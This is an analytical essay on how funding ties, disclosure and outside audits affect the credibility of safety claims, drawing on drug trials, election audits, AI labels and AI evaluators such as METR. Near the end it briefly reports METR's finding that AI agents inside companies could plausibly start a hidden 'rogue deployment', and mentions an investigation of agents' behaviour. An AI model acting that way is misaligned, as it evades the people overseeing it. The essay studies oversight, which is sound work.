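The best-known evidence supports the sceptics. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding. A reader who relied on those checks would have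 missed the problem. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

However, a ratio of 1.27 can arise in two different ways, one of which is bias in sponsored trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, or 55% overall. If sponsored trials are biased, and report success for 90% of the drugs that work and 50% of those that don't, their overall rate is 70%, which is 1.27 times as high. A favourable result should then raise a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 73% if the trial was independent, but only to 64% if a company sponsored it.

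Now suppose that sponsored trials are just as accurate as independent ones, but companies pick better drugs to test, so that 80% of them work. Sponsored trials again report success 70% of the time, but a reader should now be 91% confident that the drug works after a favourable sponsored result, more than after a favourable independent one. A reader therefore can't know from the gap in success rates alone whether to trust favourable sponsored results more or less.

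Comparing trials of similar treatments helps separate the two. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, commercial funding had no statistically significant association with the size of a treatment's apparent benefit. But where the funder was at high risk of having influenced the trial, the benefit was exaggerated by 12% on average (95% interval 3% to 21%). Nejstgaard and colleagues say this result needs confirming. Preliminary figures from a larger database, presented at the Peer Review Congress, show somewhat larger benefits in commercially funded trials generally.

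If the 12% figure is right, a company that only pays for a trial is less of a concern than one that also designs it, analyses the data or decides what to publish. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results consistent with this. Findings favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference (90% with it, 84% without). However, highly cited trials are an unusual group, and companies may fully fund trials of the drugs they have most confidence in.

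### Industry money in AI research

Commercial ties are common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on how computers process language. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for Big Tech or taken its funding. That figure would include people whose jobs there ended years earlier.

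Readers often can't see authors' commercial ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy didn't disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several technology companies.

The most detailed figures are about social media research, but the four companies involved (Meta, Google, Microsoft and X) also work in AI or have close ties to it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 papers from leading journals had at least one author with a recent tie to one of the companies, through a job, funding or joint work. Readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie, so such a declaration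 should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a tie only from 49% to 42%.

Those figures are probably too low, since public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues established for journal editors. But the definition is also broad enough to count a paper if one of its ten authors wrote something with a Google employee three years earlier, which many researchers wouldn't regard as a conflict. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) tentatively attributes non-disclosure mostly to the habits of the field and a belief that the ties don't matter.

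None of this proves that the findings are wrong. The paper on language research explicitly avoids calling conflicts of interest a problem in themselves, and there seems to be no equivalent of Cochrane's review that compares the results of industry-funded AI safety research with those of independent work. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues did find that papers with industry ties were over-represented in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms themselves behave. Even if every one of those papers is accurate, the literature as a whole could still direct attention towards users and away from companies. The same could happen in AI research if there were many good studies of how people misuse models but few of how developers train them.

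If readers penalise only the ties they can see, researchers have an incentive not to disclose theirs. Lacasse and Leo noted that drug companies would do better to disclose less, because disclosure reduces their credibility.

### From drug companies to AI developers

A system card has the developer's name on the front, so readers don't need a funding statement to know that OpenAI has a stake in what it writes about its own model. In Verasight's poll, many Americans already suspected AI companies of proposing regulations to suit themselves. Readers of a system card are in much the same position as psychiatrists who assume that a drug company paid for the trial. Adding a disclosure might change nothing even if readers distrust the card, because they may have already discounted its claims.

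The case for discounting a finding because of who paid for it is in some ways stronger for AI than for medicine. A developer assessing itself usually chooses the test, runs it, analyses the results and decides what to publish. Nejstgaard and colleagues' review found that this kind of control was associated with exaggerated benefits. Drug companies have to register trials in advance and specify the main outcomes, while AI developers mostly set their own rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as they can't audit their own accounts. The paper proposes its own evaluation method as an alternative, so its authors have a stake too. Its claim is also too strong, because a developer's bad news about its own model is often believable.

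The 12% discount is based on how much better a treatment looked, and there is no reason to expect a discount of the same size for a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

It can even be unclear which result a funder would prefer. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and safe, but a warning about an AI model can also serve as publicity. Hiscott mentions the cynical view that industry leaders stress the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. A reader who automatically believed every alarming result and doubted every reassuring one would be easy to mislead.

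Disclosure can change readers' views much more when the developer's role isn't obvious, as with a university paper with company funding, an auditor paid by the developer, or a benchmark like FrontierMath. In these cases, readers start out believing that the source is independent, as Lacasse and Leo's comparison group did.

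## Does an outside audit make a safety claim more believable?

In most experiments, people trust a company, an AI system or an election result more when they learn that someone has checked it, though the gain ranges from large to none. Researchers have seldom varied the quality of the check, so it is much less clear whether people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

### What people say they want

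Large majorities of Americans support outside checks on AI. In September 2026, 86% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. In June, Verasight found that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review of those systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

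Quinnipiac asked about standards, not audits, and a company can claim to meet an independent standard without letting anyone check. Verasight asked about review but didn't make people weigh it against anything, and some would probably agree to any proposal that sounded safe. Quinnipiac's result suggests that most would still agree after hearing about a drawback.

In another survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). People could choose more than one option, so many may see outside tests as an addition to the company's own. Only 16% thought each company should be free to write its own rules, which is roughly what a developer does when it judges a model against its own safety framework.

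People agree much less about who should be in charge of AI than about the need to oversee it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or higher on a ten-point scale, and 48% answered 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer.

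Sargent and colleagues think these people mostly had no opinion. That may be right, but someone who distrusted every institution on the list would have given the same answer. More than half of the people who chose an institution picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

The survey can't show whether people would believe an auditor, because trusting an institution to manage and operate a model is different from trusting it to check one. A person could want Google to run its own models and still want someone else to inspect them. The monitoring question gave a nonprofit as an example of a responsible entity, but the list of institutions to trust didn't include any nonprofits.

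Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* comes closer to measuring belief. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 55% said they would trust AI models more if development slowed so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. Among daily AI users, 72% said so. The sample wasn't random, and the question combined a slowdown with better evaluation, so some people may just have liked the slowdown. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, as Slovic's students were.

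### An experiment on AI audits

The most relevant experiment, presented at an academic conference in 2026, tested how 3,002 people viewed audits of AI. Companies gained from carrying out audits, but people valued internal audits less than external ones.

We would expect this order from the earlier worked example. But people can think better of a company for holding an audit without becoming more confident that its model is safe. They may also give a developer some credit for a self-audit, even though they value it less than an outside audit.

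*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for third-party audits of leading AI companies, makes the stronger claim that research in several industries consistently finds audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. "Consistently" seems too strong given the research on elections and on AI labels.

### What election audits do for confidence

Voters are in much the same position as readers of a system card. They can't recount the ballots, and the officials who ran the election would like it to look well run. Many US states check a sample of ballots after an election, partly to reassure the public.

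Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, tested this on 2,000 Americans. In one experiment, they told some people only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Others also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups read that the audited count differed from the original by either 0.02% or 1% of the vote.

Mentioning the audit alone had no measurable effect on confidence. Adding a figure slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, and 1% had about the same effect as 0.02%. Neither figure clearly raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. But an earlier experiment by Traugott and Conrad, which Jaffe and colleagues cite, found that telling voters about an audit increased their trust in the result.

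The comparison group may explain some of this, as it did in the drug trials. People who read nothing about an audit could have assumed that officials had done one anyway. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a group that was told no audit had taken place.

In their second experiment, a conjoint, participants read about pairs of counties with different audits and chose the one whose results they trusted more.

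| Feature of the audit | Raised confidence | Lowered confidence | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the results | Posted publicly (the largest gain) or given to the media | Not shared with the public (the largest loss) | |
| Share of votes checked | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Who did the audit | An outside contractor | | Local or state officials |
| Difference between the two counts | 10 ballots | | 0 or 100 ballots |

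Strangely, finding 10 errors went down better than finding none. A perfect result may look suspicious, or this may be chance.

*Trust in the Count* (Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, accepted version, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) concludes that how officials conduct an audit matters more to voters than what it finds. The draft adds the condition that the audit must not uncover exceptionally large errors.

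### Why this is both encouraging and worrying

People seem able to accept an audit that finds problems, which is encouraging for AI developers. Voters punished a county for keeping its audit results to itself, but not for a few miscounted ballots. A developer might therefore do itself more harm by withholding a report than by publishing an awkward finding. The features people rewarded also tend to make audits better, because an outsider has less reason to hide mistakes and publication lets other people look for them.

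A company can hire an outside firm, have it run thousands of easy tests, and publish a long report without learning much about its model. If people pay more attention to the format than to the findings, such a report could reassure them as much as a rigorous one, and a report with bad news might not alarm them.

However, Jaffe and colleagues' participants had a good reason not to care about the errors. None of the audits described in the experiment changed the winner, and 100 misread ballots would not change the outcome of most presidential races. The study shows only that people can overlook unimportant findings. Participants might have reacted strongly to an audit that overturned the result.

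The important findings are much harder to identify in an AI audit than in an election audit. Most readers couldn't say whether METR's one above-trend result for Mythos 5.1 is a minor problem, like ten misread ballots, or a serious one, like the wrong candidate winning. They would have to rely on the auditor's overall verdict or the developer's summary of it.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee wide acceptance either. Republicans and independents in the study strongly preferred outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this to the reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired outsiders whom Democrats attacked as partisan. An AI auditor associated with one party could lose the other's trust in the same way, since Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in AI companies has already diverged.

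Two later projects also found that presentation matters. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* reports a survey of more than 6,000 Americans around the 2024 election. Some saw a graphic about a real audit, and others saw one about recycling. Every audit graphic raised confidence in elections in the jurisdiction it described. The most effective explained the process in easy steps, and the least effective focused on the results. The Elections Group offers these graphics to officials as templates, so it has some interest in showing that they work.

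Seeing the audit did not affect people's trust in elections in their own area, their state or the country. If AI audits work the same way, a good report on one developer would do little to raise trust in its competitors. That seems right, because a check of one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, and others saw an interactive website with the audit results and images of the ballots from Leon County. They conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters. They plan to test next whether the quality of the report matters.

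### A strong audit can look weak

One small study tested how people react to a feature of election audits that can be mistaken for a weakness. A risk-limiting audit checks just enough randomly chosen ballots to make it very unlikely that a wrong result would go unnoticed. If the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough, officials recount all the ballots.

The sample can be tiny. If a candidate reportedly wins by 60% to 40%, the result can be wrong only if officials wrongly credited at least a tenth of all ballots to that candidate. The chance that 51 randomly chosen ballots would include none of those mistakes is 0.9 multiplied by itself 51 times, or about 0.5%, and it is almost the same whether three thousand or three million people voted.

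In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) described a risk-limiting audit of an invented election to 105 US residents. About three million people had voted, and the winner led by up to 20 points. At first, 70% of participants thought the audit would make them more confident in the result. The researchers then told them that the auditors had checked between 51 and 2,372 ballots, depending on the margin, and were 99% certain of the outcome. That share fell to 44%, and a third of the participants changed their answer from positive to negative.

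The audit was as strong as before and participants now knew more about it, but they expected a bigger sample. The median participant wanted auditors to check 6.9% of the ballots, or roughly 200,000. Only 5 of the 83 people who suggested a number were satisfied with as few ballots as the method requires.

The study was small and had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because the researchers asked the same question twice. Jaffe and colleagues also found that people preferred a 10% sample to a 1% sample, although 1% of a large electorate is usually more than enough when the race isn't close.

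The number of tasks in an AI evaluation doesn't show whether they would have provoked the behaviour people worry about. People who judge evaluations by size could therefore make the mistake of assuming that OpenAI's simulation, which used more than 54,000 coding tasks, was far more thorough than METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

Distrust of small samples is sometimes justified, though. Fifty-one ballots are enough only because a wrong result would require many wrong ballots, whereas a model could do serious harm with a single rare output. An auditor who wants people to trust a small sample needs to explain why it is enough. Dalela and colleagues' participants were given only the sample size and the auditors' conclusion.

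### Who signs the certificate

Few people will read an audit report, so a developer may have to communicate the result with a certificate or a label. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes research for the UK government on how people understand such certificates and labels. The government uses "assurance" to mean measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling people the result. Each of the 35 participants attended two focus groups a week apart.

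Participants mostly liked certificates, which they compared to the lion stamp on British eggs. They took a certificate to mean that someone had approved the product, and had little interest in the details. They asked for more information only after long discussion, and many already used products such as Alexa without that information. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about what it involved, and wanted an expert who wouldn't profit from the technology. They did not trust assurance from the developer alone.

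Wording affected how reassured participants felt. "Safety testing" and "validation" were reassuring, "validation" partly because the explanation mentioned an independent check. "Audit" reassured them less because it wasn't clear who was checking what, and "compliance audit" sounded like jargon. An AI company might well choose the phrase "trusted third party", but one participant called it "a bit wishy-washy", and it did little to reassure people because they weren't sure whether it meant an independent body or another business.

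Participants also disliked the idea of a product from a "certified AI company". They assumed the company would then do its own checks and put profit first. A developer that advertises a certificate for its management procedures could face the same suspicion, even if an outside body awarded it.

Focus groups with 35 people can't show how common these views are, but an experiment supports the view that it matters who does the checking. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that a seal of trust generally didn't make people trust an AI system more, but it did increase trust among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Those people may have been more trusting in general, but the result fits Avin and colleagues' argument that an audit can only help if people trust the auditor. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*,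 an experiment with 180 people on AI job interviews, similarly found that a certificate's effect depended on how trustworthy the label seemed.

Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most. This may be a problem for AI audits, since the most rigorous checks are often the hardest to explain.

Government backing seems to help too. *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman, 2025) reports a survey in nine countries and an experiment with Facebook advertisements. People who were more worried about AI more strongly preferred government regulation to companies regulating themselves. This preference was stronger in countries with good regulators but weaker in those with a strong rule of law.

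Yoganathan and colleagues then had people talk to a customer-service chatbot. Those who worried more about AI were less willing to share data with it. A signal that the service complied with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, weakened this effect and made people feel less vulnerable. This is some of the only evidence that signs of outside regulation affect people's willingness to share data as well as their beliefs. In research on data donation, however, statements about audits had no clear effect. A statement of compliance also isn't an audit, because a company can make one before any official has inspected the company.

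### Would a worthless label work just as well?

In some experiments, labels have had a large effect even though nobody had tested the AI systems. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label, also fictional, with an explanation. A second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven requirements, such as those a European Commission expert group had proposed. A third added other fictional systems, including one that recommended music.

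The table shows how many points the label added to ratings on scales from 1 to 7. "Competence" covers ability and reliability, while "good faith" covers benevolence and integrity.

| Experiment | Participants | Trust in competence | Trust in good faith | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in the whole experiment | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
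| Second, detailed label | same experiment | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, detailed label, low-stakes system | 846 in the whole experiment | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

The third experiment is the best guide because it was the largest and its sample was designed to resemble the UK population. Participants in the first two were recruited through social media and direct messages. Even the smaller gains are substantial for a logo and a few sentences. But in the third experiment, participants shown the unlabelled system read that it "has not received a certification label". This could have sounded like a criticism and lowered their trust in that system, which may explain some of the difference.

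The label had about the same effect whether the system recommended music or judged job applications. The British focus groups, however, thought certification wasn't enough for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars, and some participants wanted to see other people use the cars first. Both findings can be true, because a label may add a similar amount of trust to any system, and that amount may be enough for choosing a song but far too little for getting into a driverless car.

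In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, participants read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. They had no reason to doubt this description, and it would be reasonable for anyone who believed it to trust the system more, but a careless certifier could use exactly the same words.

Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 models are safe. A fairly strict auditor that passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones issues 800 certificates, 40 of them to unsafe models, so people are right to be 95% confident that a certified model is safe. A lax auditor that passes 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones issues 920 certificates, 160 of them to unsafe models. If people can't tell the auditors apart and are still 95% confident, they will expect about 46 unsafe models among those 920, less than a third of the real number.

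People want a certifier with expertise and no stake in the product, and they prefer larger samples and published results. These are reasonable signs of quality, but the Dalela study shows they can mislead. Knowing who the auditor is helps only people who have heard of it. Only about half of Americans had heard of Claude, so few are likely to have an informed opinion of METR.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a second-hand summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certificates increased trust at first but mattered less once people had used the system. Experience may therefore correct misplaced trust when users can see the faults, such as a certified chatbot that keeps getting simple facts wrong. Users are much less likely to notice that a model could help someone build a weapon, so people could go on trusting a bad certificate for that kind of risk for years.

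Labels might also raise trust most in the companies people trust least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes earlier work on a "trust tipping point", below which a label can raise trust and above which it adds nothing. If that holds for AI developers, those with poor reputations would gain the most from a certificate, which could be good because it would give them a reason to submit to a real audit. But if an easy audit would reassure the public just as well, a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to pick a demanding one.

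A careful company could still lose trust and users if it has no certificate. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less and were less inclined to use it. This reaction makes sense if certificates are cheap and honestly issued, because a company without one may have failed or refused the test. But if certificates are expensive, a missing one may reflect a small developer's budget rather than its safety.

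## Can an auditor be independent if the developer pays it or controls its access?

An auditor can take a developer's money and still report honestly, but this is much less likely when the developer also chooses the auditor and nobody re-checks its work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factory auditors in India gave far fewer false passes under a system in which the factories no longer chose or paid them. Some AI evaluators take no money from developers but still need their permission to see unreleased models, which gives developers a different kind of leverage over them.

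### Where a developer can influence the result

In a typical voluntary audit, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, decides what it can see, and may read the report before publication. The developer can influence the result at each of these steps without asking anyone to lie.

The developer first chooses whether to have an audit at all. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer that wants an audit has a reason to pick a lenient auditor, and auditors who know this have a reason to become lenient. Even if every auditor is honest, some will be stricter than others. In the earlier worked example, switching from an auditor that passes 20% of unsafe models to one that passes 80% lowers a reader's confidence that a passing model is safe from 95% to 83%.

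A contract can rule out a fee that depends on the audit's result, but the auditor's hope of being hired again is harder to remove. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both at risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

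Access determines what an auditor can find. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says the amount of access an evaluator gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology". According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and developers sometimes update a model during the evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. A company can also offer its best-behaved public model for testing while it uses a riskier one internally. The auditor's report on the public model would be accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a verdict on the company.

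Developers have good reasons to read an auditor's draft report, such as correcting mistakes and removing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But they could also remove the finding that readers most need. Most AI evaluations are done under confidential contracts, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer or the auditor decided what the final report said.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

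The Indian state of Gujarat introduced private environmental audits in 1996 because its High Court thought government inspections weren't enforcing pollution limits. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured emissions and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

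Their experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
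- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system to measure false reporting. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below it. Under the new system, the rate of such false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

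That changes how much a reader should trust a pass. Suppose half of all readings break the limit and auditors always pass the readings that meet it. Under the old system, 79 of every 100 readings would pass but only 50 would meet the limit, so a pass would be correct 63% of the time. Under the new system, 56 would pass, and a pass would be correct 89% of the time.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory hadn't chosen or paid it, so the new system didn't work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

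Factories with the new audits also reduced their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut back. Those factories had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. If bad results carry no penalty, an AI audit might produce a more truthful report without making the model any safer.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks alone would be weak if factories could keep hiring auditors known for leniency.

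A calculation shows why strict penalties had achieved so little. Suppose an auditor gains 100 rupees from a false report, and a re-check would always expose it. If inspectors re-check one report in five, the penalty must exceed 500 rupees to make lying unprofitable. If they re-check one in a hundred, it must exceed 10,000 rupees, and if they never re-check, no penalty is large enough.

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can distort what they report, but weaker evidence of how much changing those arrangements would improve AI audits. A second team can check a factory audit by measuring the same chemicals in the same way ten days later, although emissions vary from day to day. Two honest evaluators of an AI model may disagree about how to bring out a dangerous ability. AI also has few leading developers and few evaluators, and many of the evaluators are specialists,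 so random assignment might send a biology team to test hacking skills.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent auditor can't vouch for things it hasn't seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how deep an audit went. Many of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from demand for audits. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

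| Level | Time and cost | Access | What a good result supports | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with visible reasoning and the option to turn off some safety filters; a few internal documents and interviews | No glaring problem in one system, if the company's statements are true | Undisclosed models, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
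| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of training data and logs; past incidents; decision records; staff from several teams | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas checked | Problems in areas not checked, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
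| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it would cheat given the chance | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described the top two levels as not yet feasible.

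METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied on ten business days of access, a questionnaire and one interview, so it looks closest to level 1. An audit at that level can't rule out deliberate concealment by the developer, however honest and independent the evaluator is. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

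Under the proposal, the independence requirements also get stricter at higher levels. At level 1, auditors only have to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and bars auditors from relying on one client for their income. Level 3 adds the rule that someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. The independence rules are therefore weakest for the audits that rely most on the developer's own statements.

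Looser rules on share ownership make practical sense at first, because many AI experts own shares in leading developers and banning all of them could leave too few people to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs. The reason for delaying separate payment is less clear. Gujarat's central pool paid for audits costing about $900 each, so the arrangement isn't only for expensive, multi-year projects.

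### Who pays the evaluators?

METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by employees of leading developers or at their direction. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use, which it needs for evaluations and also uses for research and engineering. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

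The rule on employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' staff, excluding senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. She gave such donations and free model access as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. She also said that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially given the salaries AI companies offer. Turning down developers' money therefore makes METR more independent but can leave it with fewer people to do the testing.

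Apollo Research, an evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive people, generally charges its clients the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its stated policy, forbids fees that depend on the result, as well as any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff from taking part in evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Under these rules, a client that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time.

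The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by METR, RAND and six other organisations, is trying to make such rules standard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, under the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, payment should not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. The standard doesn't stop developers from paying evaluators, but it supports evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods.

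Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop shared approaches to evaluation. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption", so the network's members have their own interest in AI being adopted. A government that wants businesses to use more AI may not welcome an alarming result.

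Apollo shares some of its work more widely than the rest and redacts sensitive details. In an article summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute similarly says evaluators should state what they tested and how, but withhold material that could help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or get around a model's safeguards.

Developers could also pay for assessments without choosing the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, initially financed through the Frontier Model Forum. This resembles Gujarat's central pool and would weaken the link between a company's payment and its result. But in Gujarat, the researchers controlled the pool and assigned the auditors. If an industry body controlled the fund, evaluators could still worry about upsetting the industry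 as a whole.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators and business customers as possible sources of audit funding besides developers. It doesn't recommend a single funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

### The price of access

An evaluator can refuse developers' money and still have to compromise, as METR has. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of agents running without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

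The terms allowed companies to redact information and to make a "silent exit", withdrawing without METR revealing that they had taken part. METR's report names four companies, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was. Drug companies create the same problem when they leave unfavourable trials unpublished.

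METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date. The draft was a notice, not a request for approval, but METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

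METR published an unwelcome conclusion, which is a good sign. As in the worked example, bad news from an evaluator with a reason to please the developer deserves more weight than good news from the same evaluator. But we can't tell from this how much more critical the report would have been if METR had needed nothing from the companies.

To get access, auditors must also keep developers' information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames when discussing it. Developers could hardly share such models without this secrecy, but it means outsiders may never learn that an evaluation took place.

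The August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents had different terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they worked without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), reports that OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13.

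The investigators told readers about the redactions. Their opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This is more useful than unexplained redactions because the investigators saw the removed material and judged whether it mattered. However, they couldn't assess anything that OpenAI never showed them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter suggested that, after serious incidents, companies should have to give investigators the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gets after a crash. Such a law would do more for METR's independence than another rule about donations, because METR would no longer need the companies' goodwill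 to get access.

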